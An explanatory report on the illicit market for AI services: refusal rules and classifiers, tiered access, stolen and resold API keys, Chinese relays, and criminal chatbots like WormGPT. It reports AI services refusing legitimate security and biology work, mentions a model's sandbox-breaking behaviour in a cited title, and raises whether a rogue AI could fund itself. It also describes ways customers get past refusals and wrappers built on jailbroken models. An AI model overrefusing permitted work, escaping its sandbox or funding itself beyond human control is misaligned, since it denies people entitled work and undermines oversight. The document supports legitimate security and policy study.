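# Illicit demand for AI services: what is sold, how local models compete, and whether it could fund a rogue AI

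## What do AI services refuse to do, and for whom?

Companies that sell access to AI systems publish rules for their use, and the systems refuse requests that break those rules. A customer who asks for a fake nude picture of a real person, code to break into a stranger's computer or a recipe for a banned drug should get a refusal. Some of these customers then buy from criminal sellers, use stolen or shared accounts, or run a model on their own machine. This demand contributes to fraud and sexual abuse. It also bears on the more speculative AI safety question of whether a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs and spends money with no person or organisation in control, could fund itself by selling what these companies withhold.

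### Where a request can stop

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text, pictures or program code. Most people never handle the weights and instead use a hosted service, where the model runs in the provider's data centre. Customers reach it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. A reputable service is one whose provider publishes usage rules and enforces them. A refusal occurs when the model or the provider declines a request because of those rules.

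The rules are set out in a usage policy, which binds the customer but does not itself block prohibited uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, drew on the center's 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced the policy.

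Developers first train the model itself to decline certain requests. Many providers also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, builds one. Its staff write rules on which topics are in scope, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on the examples. They deliberately set the boundary wide enough to catch some requests that are very probably harmless. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, so the customer may get a poorer answer instead of an outright refusal.

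Providers can also act against the account. Google uses automated detection and human review to find violations, notifies the offender, restricts the whole Google account for repeat violations, and allows appeals, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The last resort is a report to the authorities. OpenAI and the maker of the chatbot Grok both report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

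Most of these controls don't apply to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. When someone runs such a model on hardware they own or rent, it is called a local model. No AI provider sees the requests or screens them with a classifier, and there is no account to close. At most, the usage policy remains as a clause in the licence. The Grok 2 licence, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, allows commercial use only by those who follow the developer's acceptable use policy, but the developer can't see how downloaded copies are used. A downloaded model keeps its training, but other people can alter that training to produce uncensored models.

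### Three kinds of refusal

Four policies cover the best-known American services: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok.

All four companies refuse some requests from every user. Each bans sexual content involving children and intimate images of real people made without their consent; SpaceXSI expressly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI also name biological and chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction in their bans. Google does not, but its bans on terrorism and illegal activity cover most of the same requests. The bans for all users also extend to help with illegal drugs. Google bans instructions for making or obtaining illegal substances, Anthropic bans their illegal production and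 sale, and OpenAI has a general ban on illicit goods.

These bans apply to everyone, though the companies may relax some of them for government work. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government bodies, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions for national security and law enforcement work. Neither company lists which bans it would relax.

A second set of refusals depends on who is asking. Only customers who pass a check can get help with advanced hacking techniques and parts of professional biology.

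The third set is material that is legal in many countries but that some providers do not want to produce. The clearest case is sexual content about adults. Anthropic bans it outright, including erotic chat. Google bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. OpenAI and SpaceXSI have no general ban. This split is at least a year old. In October 2025, Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences, aiming to push AI into biotech* mentioned that xAI and OpenAI had moved towards erotica while Google and Anthropic had not. Even where the provider has no ban, a model may still decline because of its training.

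The table lists the differences. Anthropic's page is undated, so the date given comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside analysis of the document.

| Provider | Date of policy | Sexual content about adults | Exceptions | Resale of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective 20 November 2026 | No general ban | Case by case, for approved partners | Needs prior approval |
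| Anthropic | Effective 12 November 2026 | Banned | Verification programmes for security and life sciences; some government contracts | Banned unless authorised |
| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Banned, with exceptions | Education, documentary, science, art, or substantial public benefit | Not mentioned |
| SpaceXSI | Effective 14 August 2026 | No general ban; sexual depictions of real people banned | Official testers, or written consent | Banned |

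The columns have different consequences for customers. Someone who wants erotic fiction and gets a refusal from Claude can try a lawful competitor. All four policies ban making a fake nude of a classmate, so someone who wants one has to leave the reputable services or find one that enforces its ban badly. Enforcement varies. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a product review for parents, reported weak safety guardrails, explicit sexual content and poor identification of teenage users.

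### Tiered access

Under tiered access, a provider gives vetted users help that it refuses to the public. Providers adopt it because many dangerous requests look exactly like useful ones. A company that tests a client's network uses the same methods as an intruder. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gives both medical examples and adds that capable wrongdoers know how to pass off a dangerous task as ordinary research. The provider may therefore be unable to tell from the text of a request whether it is dangerous, so it vets the user instead.

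Anthropic gives some users a Claude model with fewer safeguards than the public version. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, members of the public may use Fable 5.1 to find weaknesses in software, but requests to write an exploit (code that uses a weakness to break in) or do penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) go to a less capable Opus model. Requests for research and development in the life sciences also go to Opus.

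A customer who needs the full model applies to the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. At first Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States. By November it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same plan. In a statement carried by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company explained the split by saying that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer that model to all users.

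OpenAI has a more complex system of access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" on its own scale for hacking ability. The public version has standard safeguards. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a programme for security professionals with two levels of approval. Blue is meant for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Red adds advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and gives access to models that OpenAI trained specially for such work.

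Permissions depend on the model as well as the level of approval. As of late November 2026, OpenAI gave Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, another general model, but kept Astra's standard safeguards in place for them unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires both Red and a further approval. Even then, some refusals remain, and customers may not resell the access or pass it on to clients.

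These terms have become narrower for people who work alone. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) described both levels as open to approved individuals and organisations. In September, *Path to Astra* described a plan to extend Astra's advanced security functions from a group of testers to Blue users. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, and Blue by itself no longer unlocked Astra. An honest freelance researcher could therefore pass OpenAI's check and still get the same refusals as the public from Astra, the company's strongest general model.

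### Legitimate work caught by mistake

AI services refuse legitimate requests often enough that providers treat it as a commercial problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for cyber defenders across the leading models but gave no number. The best measure would be the share of legitimate requests in a field that a service declines, but no published figure measures this.

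For its August announcement, OpenAI created an internal test of high-risk security requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model, completed 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI says that Blue access removes the screening around the model. Removing it raised completions by only half a percentage point, so in this test the model's training alone was enough to stop nearly every request. The company chose requests that an attacker might equally well send, and ordinary security work includes many milder ones, so the 98.5% refusal rate does not show how often OpenAI refuses honest professionals.

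Anthropic's figures come from real use and start from a much lower rate. In June 2026 SecurityWeek reported, from early usage data, that at least 95% of sessions with Fable 5 ran without any switch to a weaker model. The other 5% or less includes the switches Anthropic wanted. But most sessions have nothing to do with security or biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have been blocked constantly even though the average was low.

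Anthropic has since reported several reductions in how often its safeguards intervene. In August it cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday medical and educational questions. Fable 5.1 brought around 60% fewer security interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5.2 then had about 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Together, these cuts would leave roughly a sixth of the original security blocks and a tenth of the biology ones, though this is a rough calculation because Anthropic did not measure each cut on the same products. Part of the decline with Fable 5.1 also came from Anthropic starting to allow searches for vulnerabilities, rather than from correcting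 mistaken blocks.

For professional chemists and biologists, the change has been smaller than the percentages suggest. In August, Fable still passed questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use Opus models for the time being. These refusals deliberately covered whole fields, including honest questions, so a better classifier would not have removed them. The figures include no separate rate for chemistry.

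Some of these customers look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. One founder's account is weak evidence of how many customers are looking, but it suggests that some people who want models with fewer refusals have lawful uses for them, and that counting everyone who seeks such a model would overstate the number of criminals.

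### Grey market and black market

The grey market consists of services that are legal in some places or for some uses but that reputable providers refuse to offer, and of access sold against a provider's terms. For example, a shop might buy ordinary Claude subscriptions, pool them and sell the capacity to programmers who write harmless software. Anthropic forbids routing other people's requests through consumer subscriptions, so the shop breaches its contract even though its customers' work is lawful.

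The black market is trade in services whose sale or use is a crime. A seller who takes orders for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and writes it with a model is part of this market, whichever model he uses and however he got it. The shop with the pooled subscriptions is part of it too if it paid for them with stolen credit cards, though its customers may never notice.

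## Where can a refused customer go, and what decides the choice?

A customer refused by an AI service can keep trying with an ordinary account, buy access to the same models from a reseller, pay a criminal seller, or run a local model. Many people who have never been refused also take some of these routes, because they want a lower price or live in a country where the service isn't sold.

### The four routes

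An ordinary account is the easiest place to start because it takes little more than an email address and a payment card. It gives access to the strongest models on public sale, but they may refuse a request. To get around refusals, some customers disguise what a request is for or move to a provider they think is less strict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. A provider can only describe the offenders it caught, so these cases don't show how many others got what they wanted.

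VoidLink, a set of programs for breaking into Linux computers and controlling them, shows how much a commercial tool can do for a skilled offender. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), Check Point's analysts first thought a team had spent months writing it. Files that the developer had left exposed showed that one person had written it with the paid version of a programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The developer, who already knew a great deal about security, produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week.

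The main risk of trying to get around a model's refusals is a ban. Forum members who asked how to do this with Claude heard that the easy public methods had stopped working and that people who develop new ones eventually lose their accounts.

With resold access, a customer uses a reputable service through accounts or keys that someone has stolen, pooled or obtained by fraud. A key is a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. The buyer sets existing software to send requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them to the provider and returns the answers. The provider sees the reseller's account instead of the buyer's, and the reseller can read everything the buyer sends.

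Criminal sellers offer a ready-made product, usually a chatbot advertised as having no restrictions. Check Point also saw a few forum members with local models offer to produce restricted output for others. Buying takes hardly any skill, but the chatbots have mostly failed to do what their sellers promised. Customers also risk exposure. In 2026 intruders breached WormGPT, one of the best-known brands, and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026).

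A customer who runs a model locally can choose an uncensored one and doesn't risk a ban. But they have to find the hardware, set up the model and usually accept weaker output than the best hosted models give.

| | Ordinary account | Resold access | Criminal seller | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Full | Usually 40 to 97% off | Few current prices published | High at first if the customer has to buy hardware |
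| Capability | Strongest public models, with refusals | The same models, if the seller is honest | Uncertain, often poor | Usually below the best hosted models |
| Skill | Little, until the model refuses | Little | Least | Most |
| Privacy | Provider can read requests and report them | Reseller can read requests; provider may not know who sent them | Seller can read requests and may leak customer records | No AI provider sees requests |
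| Risk of a ban | High for repeated violations | Falls on the reseller's account, but interrupts service | Depends on whose model the seller uses | None |
| Risk of being cheated | Low | High | High | Low |

### What buyers say they want

In Check Point's review, forum members ranging from beginners to established criminals consistently said they were looking into local models to avoid moderation, avoid account bans and keep their activities private. These reasons all follow from how reputable services enforce their rules.

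Few of them had managed to act on these wishes. One active seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive", and other members kept comparing commercial models by how often each refused. In early 2026, then, most of these people put capability ahead of freedom from refusals. But the evidence comes from open forums, and Check Point notes that the most capable offenders leave far fewer traces there.

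The balance may have shifted since. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek had climbed sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards had begun to rank models by how readily they comply. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%, while discussion of AI overall grew by 45%. Discussion of how to get around existing models' refusals grew by about three quarters and remained the biggest topic. These figures measure discussion, which can far exceed actual use.

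Customers also have motives unrelated to refusals. *Free tokens for sale*, an August 2026 study by the login software company Okta, lists price first, with discounts of 70 to 90% on subscriptions. It lists access second. Customers in China often can't buy directly from the leading American companies, because either the Chinese government blocks the service or the provider won't sell there. The study also mentions anonymity, payment in cryptocurrency and customer support.

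Wanting anonymity could belong to either group of motives. A fraudster wants to hide the content of his requests from the provider, while a programmer in Shanghai may only want to hide her location. If Anthropic sold to her directly, she might have no reason to use a reseller.

Some people will pay extra for access. In *Код вне доступа*, Белый (2026) reported for the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Russians were overpaying for Claude accounts that might not work, so a discount can't be attracting those buyers.

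### Stolen accounts

Many companies use AI models through a cloud account that bills them for the computing they use. Anyone who steals the login can run models at the company's expense, a crime that security firms call LLMjacking. In June 2024 the security firm Sysdig documented thieves who targeted ten hosted models and sold access to other criminals. It estimated that a victim who didn't notice the theft could lose more than $46,000 a day.

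An experiment reported by Krebs on Security (2024) showed that some of the buyers wanted sexual role-play. The security firm Permiso deliberately exposed one of its own Amazon cloud keys on the public code site GitHub and logged every request made with it. Within minutes, a service selling sexual role-play had picked up the key. Over two days it made more than 75,000 successful calls to the models, almost all of them sexual, and these accounted for most of a $3,500 bill. Much of the role-play was harmless, but some depicted rape and child sexual abuse. Permiso suspected a link with the role-play site Chub because almost every character name in its logs also appeared there. Chub replied that its models ran on its own equipment and that it took no part in such attacks.

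Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 also concerns resale for forbidden purposes. The company sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and payment; and users. Microsoft says members collected customers' keys that had leaked onto public sites, used them to get into AI services, altered what those services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, identifies the services as Azure OpenAI and the image generator DALL-E. These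 are still only Microsoft's allegations in a civil suit.

By early 2026 the trade had larger sellers and a division of labour. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that Pillar Security discovered, which resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40 to 60% and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that in May 2026 an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through one company's account in two minutes, and that the security firm CrowdStrike thought many of them came from a reseller's customers.

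Google's researchers describe one group that breaks into companies and another that runs "LLM Mixers", services that gather stolen access and sell it by subscription. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) gives the example of Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled the keys. Some other sellers promise free replacements for banned accounts, and discounts reach 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article.

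A victim's loss is a poor guide to what the seller earns. One thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month.

### Free credits and Chinese relays

Resellers can also get cheap access without breaking into anyone's account. Cloud companies give new customers free credit, and some resellers open or buy accounts in bulk to collect it. Okta studied one such shop, Poison Claude, which sells access to Anthropic's models. Its operators charge 5 to 15% of the official price per token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. They also sell monthly plans that limit requests instead of tokens. On their website, they attribute the discount to bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers.

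A configuration mistake let Okta's researchers see the shop's own count of 881 users, 872 of them active. This is better evidence than an advertisement because the operators hadn't meant to publish it. But Okta doesn't explain what counted as active, and the number of users doesn't show how much they paid. A similar shop, Ecomagent, claimed to draw on credits meant for start-ups and had nearly 970 users, according to The Hacker News. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and considered them a fraction of the total.

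Stolen logins and keys also supply this end of the trade. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports that Okta analysed a file of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The file contained thousands of logins that still worked, many of them for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, but only a few dozen provider keys.

The Chinese market appears to be much larger. Its resellers run servers outside the country that forward requests to American providers. These servers are called relays, or "transfer stations" in Chinese. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain in which merchants register accounts in bulk, relay operators pool them, and smaller resellers buy wholesale from the operators. Customers typically pay one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and relays generally charge 70 to 90% less than the official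 price. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese contributor to the forum LessWrong reports similar prices, with dozens of relays on the shopping site Taobao charging a tenth to a fifth of the official price.

Qian gives several explanations for the low prices. Operators use up free credits, buy other people's unused allowances, and split one $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards, though nobody knows how many. Some operators may also sell their customers' requests, and the answers they receive, as training data for other models. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from these sales, but she could not verify it.

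Estimates of the market's size are rough. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* cites South Korean and American reports that 6 of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building resold AI access, and that tens of thousands of such businesses existed nationwide. The larger figure has no stated method. The legal position is clearer. Qian explains that an unregistered relay breaks Chinese rules on AI services. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) calls the resale illegal and argues that the US government has the tools to pursue the sellers.

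Most of the Chinese customers Qian describes are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model than they can otherwise get or afford. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of the papers were by authors in places such as China where providers restrict access. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* found that people using stolen access in early 2025 produced sexual content, malicious scripts and school essays.

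Resale therefore shows that people want capable models at a discount. Measuring how much of the demand is for forbidden output requires seeing the requests, as Permiso did, and much of what the customers in that case wanted was legal sexual fiction that Anthropic chooses not to provide. Buying from a relay also doesn't remove the model's refusals unless the operator has added a way around them. Zhang and colleagues sent three resellers harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three returned less harmful answers than Google's own service did. For the other models, the resellers' answers were more harmful in some cases and less harmful in others.

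### The risk of being cheated

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and pass the request to a cheap one, and the buyer has no simple way to tell. Zhang and colleagues identified models by characteristic patterns in their answers and tested 24 combinations of reseller and model, of which 11 failed the identity check. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. Answers obtained through resellers were sometimes clearly worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper.

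*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and more sellers. The researchers bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and compared the answers with those from the official services. The answers differed suspiciously at 7 of the 10 relays that undercut the official price and at 2 of the other 10. With so few relays, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the link between low price and poor quality is likely but unproven. The study excluded relays that accept only cryptocurrency, so its results are weak evidence about shops like Poison Claude, which sells for cryptocurrency.

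Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. Where the researchers could check account balances, the relays had charged for the number they reported. A customer who sends a request of 10,000 input tokens could therefore pay for 70,000. Even with a 90% discount on each token, that customer would save only 30% on input.

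Some buyers get nothing. One seller charged Okta's researchers $40 for an account on an AI video service and falsely claimed that it would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. He had a history of cheating customers, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned him.

### One customer's monthly bill

A customer who sends 100 requests a day, or 3,000 a month, would pay $150 a month at the provider's official per-token rate if each request cost 5 cents. The actual cost depends on the model and the length of the request, but Permiso's bill in 2024 came to just under 5 cents a call.

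| Route | Basis of the estimate | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, paid by the token | 3,000 requests at 5 cents | $150 |
| Ordinary account, flat subscription | Legitimate plans comparable to Jet Night | $100 to $250 |
| Resold access, paid by the token | Poison Claude, at 5 to 15% of $150 | $7.50 to $22.50 |
| Resold access, flat subscription | Jet Night | About $60 |
| Criminal seller | No current price for WormGPT; Chub's uncensored role-play in 2024 | Unknown; from $5 for role-play |
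| Local model | Forum estimates of $5,000 to $50,000, spread over three years | $139 to $1,389, plus electricity |

Longer requests change the price ranking. The calls that fed Jet Night cost the victim nearly $2 each. At $2 a call, the same 3,000 requests would cost $6,000 at official prices and $300 to $900 from Poison Claude. Either flat subscription would be cheaper, if its limits allowed that much use.

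A customer who is content with an open-weight model has little to gain from a reseller. Bitsight found a reseller offering GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, against $1.12 from the official service. At 3,000 requests a month of 10,000 tokens each, input would cost $33.60 from the official service and $1.59 from the reseller. The customer would save about $32 a month, but the reseller could read every request.

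The hardware estimates come from forum discussions and cover a wide range of performance. A person who already owns a suitable computer pays little beyond electricity. Someone who buys a $50,000 machine for 100 requests a day could use a stronger model for far less money, so they are paying for privacy and a model that doesn't refuse.

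## What do the AI chatbots sold to hackers deliver?

Most criminal chatbots deliver answers from an ordinary model that another company built. Some are wrappers, which give someone else's model a new name and pass customers' requests to it. Others run an open-weight model on servers the seller controls. A few sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

Security companies have supplied almost all the evidence on these products since 2024. They sell defences against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to make criminals' tools sound powerful and popular. But when they analyse a chatbot, they usually find it less impressive than the seller advertised. These findings are easier to believe than the companies' claims about how fast the market is growing.

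### WormGPT and its imitators

The original WormGPT launched in March 2023, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro. Kaspersky, another security company, said it closed that August because of widespread alarm about the product, as CNews reported in *Специалисты Kaspersky Digital Footprint Intelligence обнаружили в даркнете почти 3000 сообщений* (2024). Kaspersky also found that many of the websites and advertisements offering WormGPT were scams. There were so many that WormGPT's makers had begun warning customers about them before it closed.

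Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots that used it and thought it very unlikely that any descended from the original. One operator was asking for investment in a new unrestricted model and claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a claim Trend Micro had not confirmed. Since anyone can use the name, a finding about one WormGPT may not apply to another.

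The later versions rely on existing models. Malwarebytes' *Jailbroken AIs are helping cybercriminals to hone their craft* (2025) described research that traced one version to Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers thought someone had trained it further on criminal material.

In November, the Russian magazine Хакер (2025) reported on tests of WormGPT 4 by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Access cost from $50 a month to $220 for life, and the sellers would not say which model they used. When the testers asked for ransomware, the chatbot wrote a program that encrypted files and left a ransom note. A person would still have to rework the code to get it past standard defences.

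The same researchers tested the free chatbot KawaiiGPT. It wrote a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or card details) and several simple attack programs, so by late 2025 anyone selling a basic criminal chatbot was competing with it. Ciancaglini and Sancho classify KawaiiGPT as a wrapper that relies on commercial models including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2.

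### Buying and testing the first generation

The only large academic study of these products, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), dates from the first wave. It searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. The researchers filtered the listings with GPT-4, checked the results by hand, and found only 25 advertisements for criminal chatbots, placed by 11 vendors and covering 14 services.

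The researchers then added 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot with their own instructions. These make up most of the study's headline total of 212.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 commercial services. They paid for seven and got two as free samples. They identified the underlying model in seven of the nine from the source code, the network traffic or the style of the answers. Six used OpenAI models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

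To test quality, the researchers sent each service 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, three times each. They counted how much of the code compiled, meaning the computer accepted it as a valid program, and how many emails were both readable and able to pass a spam filter.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Readable emails that passed the filter |
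|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Price did not predict quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse at both code and emails than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The sellers' technique mattered a great deal, since EscapeGPT and XXXGPT got very different results from the same OpenAI model.

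Code from these services may compile and still be useless to an attacker. Lin and colleagues asked the services for programs to exploit two known weaknesses in a call-centre system, then installed the system and ran the programs against it. Of 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. Sixteen of the 22 only printed a description of the weakness or fetched a web page about it. The services did better against a training program with deliberate weaknesses, where seven of 39 attacks succeeded, but those attacks were generic and basic.

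The phishing material was also worse than what criminals had written without AI. The researchers showed emails and websites to 83 American adults, who recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written by people. The figures for websites were 73% and 58%. The test left out sender addresses and web addresses, which people often use to spot a fraud, so it measured only the quality of the text and design.

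These results describe models that are now obsolete, and a wrapper around a 2026 model would write much better code. The study's evidence on how the businesses worked is less dated. When OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when their websites closed. By March 2024, only four of the nine services were still running. They included FreedomGPT, which used an open-weight model, but also XXXGPT, which did not.

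### Sellers who deliver nothing

Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. All three websites promised to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment was confirmed, but the researchers received nothing. Their seven other purchases succeeded. Ten purchases are too few to estimate the rate of fraud across the whole market, but forum members had reported the same experience with WormGPT and FraudGPT, and had also called DarkBERT and DarkBARD scams.

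The sales pages gave buyers little warning, since none carried a scam report and complaints appeared only in separate discussion threads. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the Russian company Solar, told the newspaper Vedomosti that dishonest sellers also benefit because someone who has paid for an attack tool is unlikely to ask the police for help getting a refund.

### What WormGPT earned

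WormGPT is the only criminal chatbot whose income researchers have traced through payment records. Lin and colleagues found a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address used for WormGPT sales. Transactions in both currencies are public, so they could count the payments received between 20 July and 12 September 2023: 27 in bitcoin and 57 in ether. They checked that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices and reported revenue of $28,325, or $15,965 a month.

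The dollar figure is probably too high. The study values 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783 and 2.41 ether at $1,542, which implies prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether. In those weeks, bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000, and ether never fell below about $1,500. The two dollar amounts are very close to the market prices of one bitcoin and one ether in mid-October 2023, which suggests that the researchers added the prices of single coins by mistake.

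At the prices of the time, the payments were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000, or around $6,000 a month. This corrected total also fits WormGPT's subscription price of €109 a month (about $120 at the time) better than the published total does. It averages $120 to $140 per payment, compared with $337 for the published total.

WormGPT may have had other addresses, in which case it earned more. Some of this money came from people who, like the researchers, paid and got nothing, so the total shows what buyers were willing to pay but is weak evidence of what they received.

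### Wrappers with a false label

Sellers now often claim to have their own model, partly because a wrapper sounds easy to copy and easy for a provider to shut off. Rapid7, another security company, looked at the market in early 2026 and concluded that most services had no original model. They relied on wrappers, open-weight models with extra training, or jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its rules. Ciancaglini and Sancho say this is because training a competitive model takes an enormous amount of computing, data and skill, while using one that someone else trained takes far less.

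Their main example is Xanthorox, which is supposed to give customers an uncensored model running on the seller's own hardware for $300 a month. Its creator announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. He says it is for security research and threatens to ban customers who use it for phishing or malware.

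Trend Micro's researchers concluded that Xanthorox almost certainly sends the requests to mainstream models through disguised channels, and that at least one of those models is Google's Gemini. They also judged that no uncensored model available for download at the time was as powerful as the Gemini version behind Xanthorox. If they are right, customers got a better model than the seller claimed to have, but not the privacy and independence he had promised, because Google could read the requests and cut off Xanthorox's access.

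Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* described a screen recording of Xanthorox as an advertising stunt and said that alarmed posts on security blogs had added to the product's mystique. Security firms' public warnings about a criminal product can therefore help advertise it.

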